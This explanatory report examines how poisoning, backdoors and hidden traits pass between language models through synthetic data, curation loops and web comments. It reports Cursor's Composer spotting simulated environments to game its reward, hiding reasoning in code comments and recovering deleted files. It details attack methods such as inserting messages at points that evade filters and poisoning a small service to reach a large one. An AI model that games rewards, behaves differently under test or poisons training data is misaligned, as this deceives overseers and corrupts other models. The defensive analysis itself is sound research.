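A test can also miss an attack because it doesn't cover the affected behaviour. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, one of the company's main tests, whose tasks come from real coding sessions of its own engineers. CursorBench measures code quality and the model's conduct as well as whether the code works. Its typical task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. This makes it more realistic, and outsiders cannot easily plant tasks in it, which can be a route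 for attack. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), coding agents that had improved themselves on poisoned test tasks wrote insecure code while still solving the tasks. However, CursorBench reflects what one company's engineers work on, so it would probably miss an attack on a library they never use.

Cursor acknowledges in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) that existing benchmarks do not capture communication style and effort well. Testing might therefore miss a slow change in how readily the model agrees with a programmer or how often it leaves work unfinished.

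The model may also behave differently in tests. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to get a better reward. He was talking about training, but if the same thing happens in tests before release, a good result would be weaker evidence of how the model treats real users.

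Monitoring during training and use can fill some of these gaps. Cursor's staff discovered the needless questions by tracking how often the model edited code. While training Composer 2, they noticed that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and while they were training Composer 2.5, their monitoring tools detected the model recovering deleted information from leftover files. These habits were fairly conspicuous, however, whereas a rise in one particular security flaw would go unnoticed unless someone was counting instances of it.

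Another option is to keep hostile users from deciding the reward. In the CLaaS experiment, a second model played a user who tried to make the assistant break its rules and who adapted as the assistant improved. Training on these conversations with the best method raised the share in which the assistant followed the rules from 27.2% to 75.2%. A separate checker decided whether the assistant had followed the rules, so the attacks became useful training data. This works for rules that a program can check. It is much harder to apply to whether an answer is helpful or pleasant, which companies try to learn from user reactions.

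### Cursor's data after the sale to SpaceX

It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour loop. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on August 14, 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The company's current in-house model is Grok 4.7. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7* describes a long training run weighted towards problems that take many hours, but does not mention retraining on live reactions.

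Data from Cursor is now used to train models other than Composer. In May 2026 Musk wrote that a lot of it had gone into training a new Grok foundation model, with more to come. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's AI division had trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. Musk did not say what kind of Cursor data was used. If it included users' sessions with Composer, an attacker who had influenced Composer could also have affected Grok, and restoring an older version of Composer would not undo the effect on Grok.

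## When a tampered model's outputs train the next model

An attack on Composer could have spread to Grok only if its effects showed up in the data Grok learned from. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how often tampering passes from one language model to another this way. In their scenario, an attacker poisons the training data of a first model. A developer then sends this model many ordinary questions, which the attacker can't influence, and trains a second model on the answers.

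### Why ordinary poisoning rarely spreads

Most of the attacks worked on the first model, but the planted content almost never appeared in its answers to ordinary questions. Liang and colleagues report a rate below 0.1%, although their detailed results include several higher values, up to 1.1%.

They attribute this to how rarely people ask about the poisoned subjects. In three public datasets with about 4.3 million questions, between 0.00% and 0.24% of the questions touched on those subjects, so a model that has learned a false fact about one of them will seldom repeat it. Poisoning the first model more heavily doesn't help the attacker, because people still ask the same questions. Backdoors spread even less easily, since ordinary questions do not contain the trigger.

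A low percentage is less reassuring in a large dataset. The reported rates are consistent with sets of about 4,000 to 5,000 answers, in which 0.1% is four or five answers. In a set of a million, 0.1% would be 1,000 answers, all on the attacked subject. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant a backdoor, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. A large synthetic dataset might therefore still pass on an ordinary false claim.

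### A message hidden in unrelated answers

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that does spread. The attacker inserts the message into ordinary answers on other subjects, so that a model trained on them learns to include it whatever the question. The message usually goes after a common phrase that many different words could follow. Another language model can write linking sentences so that the insertion reads more smoothly.

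The researchers tested this on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They altered 2% of about 5,000 training examples and counted how many of the model's new answers contained the message.

| How the attacker planted the message | Opinion about a politician | False value for the constant e | Praise for one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions and answers | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
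| At the start of ordinary answers | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| At random points in ordinary answers | 65% | 40% | 67% |
| After phrases of four words chosen by the method | 86% | 62% | 88% |
| At chosen points, with linking sentences | 23% | 14% | 58% |

Random placement alone produced most of the effect, so choosing phrases carefully matters less than putting the message in the middle of ordinary text. For backdoors, the rate rose from at most 0.45% to between 22% and 67%. The attack often worked less well on the first model, but mixing both kinds of poisoned example largely fixed this.

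A model that reproduced its training data exactly would have inserted the message in 2% of its answers. The takeover thresholds calculated earlier assume this, but here the message became many times more common without anyone selecting it. The paper's theory suggests which insertion points should work best, but it does not explain why the model inserts the message so much more often than its training data did.

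Liang and colleagues report that the attack then succeeded on the second model about as often as on the first. The infection rates overstate the harm because they count every answer that contains the planted words, including one in which the model wrote that e is 3.14 and immediately added that this is actually the value of π. The planted messages could also look very out of place, such as a remark about Donald Trump in a letter to an estate agent about gardens.

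### Looking for the message in the data

The researchers tried a filter that uses a language model to score how improbable each stretch of text is and flags sudden jumps in the score. It caught 87% of the examples with randomly placed messages, but only 29% of those with chosen insertion points and linking sentences. It also flagged 13.6% of clean examples. In a set of 5,000 examples with 100 poisoned in the second way, the filter would miss 71 of the poisoned examples and discard about 670 clean ones.

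Counting repeated sentences might work better. The attack used only three wordings for each message, and a sentence that appears in a large share of answers on unrelated subjects is easy to find. The developer of the second model can look for it most easily, because the message is much more common in the first model's output than in the first model's training data. Liang and colleagues did not test this check, and an attacker could evade it by varying the wording.

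### Comments on websites

Attackers can also leave messages where developers collect training text. Graf and colleagues, whose planted brand preferences faded when models learned to follow instructions, studied how website comments could reach a training set. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites.

Among 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced these with planted ones, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text from a page. Of these, 5.5% passed filters for format, language and quality. The chance that a randomly chosen page carries a planted comment into the training set is therefore

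3.4% · 71.9% · 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if all had comments. The filters barely distinguished planted comments from real ones, as 7.2% of the documents with their original comments passed. Asking GPT-4.1 to improve the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly increase how often they passed.

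These figures may be too high, because many sites block automated posts. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they proved useless for this attack because the researchers found no text from advertisers in more than a million advertising slots in saved pages.

Some developers create synthetic training data by having a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 300 poisoned documents of each kind this way.

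| Planted content | Survived one rewriting |
|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a request | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger for the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of earlier text | 1.0% |

Rewriting removes most triggers, and a backdoor is useless without its trigger. Rewriting is a poor defence against false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves a text's claims. It would reduce false claims relative to true ones only if the rewriting model dropped false claims more often, and this test included no true claims for comparison. The researchers also did not train a model on the rewritten documents.

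Developers could remove comments before training or filter them separately, be more suspicious of pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare versions of a page over time. None of these proposed defences has been tested yet.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

All these filters can work only if tampering leaves something in the text to find. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where it does not. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students named owls as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training.

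Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Nature Asia's Japanese summary says that students of a harmful teacher produced harmful answers even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. A filter that checks each item for harmful content would therefore let the data through. A developer who suspects the teacher could instead discard everything it wrote. Nature Asia (2026) notes that the traits tested were simple and the mechanism was unclear.

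Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. When data passes between companies, the two models will often have different bases. Retraining loops are more exposed because successive versions usually descend from the same model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found further restrictions. LoRA is a less demanding form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition is the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by r and r by 4,096, where r is called the rank. At rank 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

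In Nief and colleagues' experiments with open models, a trait passed on most strongly at an intermediate rank that varied by animal. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% when tested without one. With a different prompt in both stages and a lower rank, the figure reached 97.9%.

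The effect is therefore fragile, but a service that always uses the same system prompt could meet the conditions by accident. Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA also explains the results with GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who had found that the trait passes from teacher to student through the few positions where the two would predict different tokens. Leaving these positions out of training removed the effect.

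In all these experiments the teacher already had the trait, so they don't show whether someone who only votes on a clean model's outputs could plant a trait by favouring certain number sequences.

### Two models that learn from each other

Data can also flow in both directions between models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyses two models that repeatedly train on real data, their own outputs and each other's. Users select some of these outputs by the Bradley-Terry rule, and each model's users have their own reward function. The paper proves that the pair settles into a stable state if both models train on enough real data.

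Suppose the developer of model A then adds more of the outputs that A's users selected. Let d be the direction in which these outputs push A's parameters, and g the direction that would most improve model B for B's own users. A matrix C translates the push on A into a push on B, and a matrix S accounts for the echoes that follow as the models keep learning from each other. In the long run, the change in how well B suits its users is proportional to

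g · (S C d)

If this product is negative, honest curation of A harms B by moving it away from what B's users want. The same kind of formula, without C, gives the effect on A itself, which can also be negative.

Honest curation could harm the model it is meant to improve, though it is less obvious how. The paper illustrates this with a model that captions images and another that draws images from captions, but with its numbers the pair would swing ever more widely instead of settling. In a simpler example that does settle, suppose users' choices directly raise the accuracy of the captions by one unit but remove one unit of detail. The image model then draws simpler pictures, and half of the lost detail is missing again from the next captions. This repeats, so the total loss is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two units. If each missing unit of detail lowers accuracy by 0.8 units, the captions lose 1.6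 units of accuracy and gain only one, so the users' choices make them less accurate overall.

The researchers tested the theory on two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. One group of simulated users liked warm colours and the other liked cool ones. In each round, half of the training data was real and half was curated. The researchers then raised the curated share to 60% for the warm model only and ran the loop for 54 rounds.

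When the cool model got all its curated images from the warm model, its pictures turned warm and its users' average reward fell. Extra curation of the warm model made this worse. The extra curation lowered the warm model's reward in another setting, where that model took more of its data from the cool one. When both models took most of their synthetic data from each other (70% and 80%), neither pleased its users much, and the colours drifted back towards those of real photographs. In the other settings, many pictures became almost a single colour, so the experiment was a stress test rather than a simulation of a realistic service.

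### A change that the usual tests miss

A second experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. One summarised long news articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each learned from 1,024 training examples, using only the other's outputs and no real data.

Formulas scored the outputs in place of users. A summary could earn up to 0.55 points for length and 0.55 for covering the article's most frequent words, and could lose up to 0.6 for copying. The ideal length was 12 tokens, and a 16-token summary earned only about 0.07 points for length. A paraphrase could earn 0.45 points for keeping the original length, 0.35 for formal wording and 0.3 for copying a moderate amount.

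The two models' scores on their own tasks stayed nearly unchanged. Each model's score by its own formula rose when it worked on the other's kind of text. The summariser, for example, had learned to shorten short texts, but this hardly affected its summaries of long articles. The harm seen in the image experiment did not appear here, at least not on the tasks the models were built for.

The researchers warn that this does not prove safety, since a narrow test can miss a large change elsewhere. An attacker could benefit from what the test misses, as with Cursor's tests.

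### Attacking a large service through a small one

An attacker could attack a well-defended service indirectly by controlling how a smaller service's model answers a question, then waiting for the larger service to train on that model's outputs.

The two-answer example shows how much the larger service would have to import. Suppose its users see pools of two and favour the good answer 60 to 40, and nobody attacks it directly. A share s of its training data on the question comes from the smaller service, where the bad answer has already taken over. The share b of the bad answer on the larger service then changes as follows:

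b_next = s + (1 − s) · [b − 0.2 · b(1 − b)]

The bad answer's share of the larger model's output settles at s / (0.2 · (1 − s)), capped at 100%. This share is 26% when s = 5% and 56% when s = 10%. It reaches 100% once s is one sixth, which is also the takeover threshold for hostile votes. Unlike voting, importing bad answers works even if the larger model has never produced the bad answer before.

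Attacking a large service through a small one can take far fewer hostile votes than attacking it directly. By the earlier figures, a direct attack takes 4,000 hostile votes if the large service has 20,000 honest votes on the question, while slightly more than 100 are enough on a small service with 500 honest votes. The large service's developer can prevent the indirect attack by limiting how much of its data on any one subject comes from a single outside source.

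This calculation is hypothetical. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* includes no attacker, and the attacker in Liang and colleagues' experiments tampered with training data directly instead of voting.

### One passage or many generations

There is fairly strong evidence that tampering can pass from one language model to the next. In experiments by separate groups, embedded messages, planted claims and hidden traits all passed through at least one such transfer under some conditions.

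The main evidence on longer chains of language models comes from an additional test by Liang and colleagues, who trained five generations in a row, each on the previous one's answers. The success of ordinary poisoning dropped sharply after the first generation, while that of the embedded messages stayed high and in some cases rose. The image experiment ran much longer, for 54 rounds, but all its simulated users were honest and half of the data was real at the start.

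Liang and colleagues did not select answers between their five generations, and selection could change the result. Suppose 70% of a model's answers contain an out-of-place message, and users who see four answers always pick a clean one if they can. All four contain the message in 24% of cases, so its share of the selected answers falls from 70% to 24%. If the next model reproduced this mix, one more round would reduce the share to 0.3%. The message would last longer if the model overshot, as Llama 3 did, if an automated judge ignored the message, or if hostile voters picked the answers that contained it.
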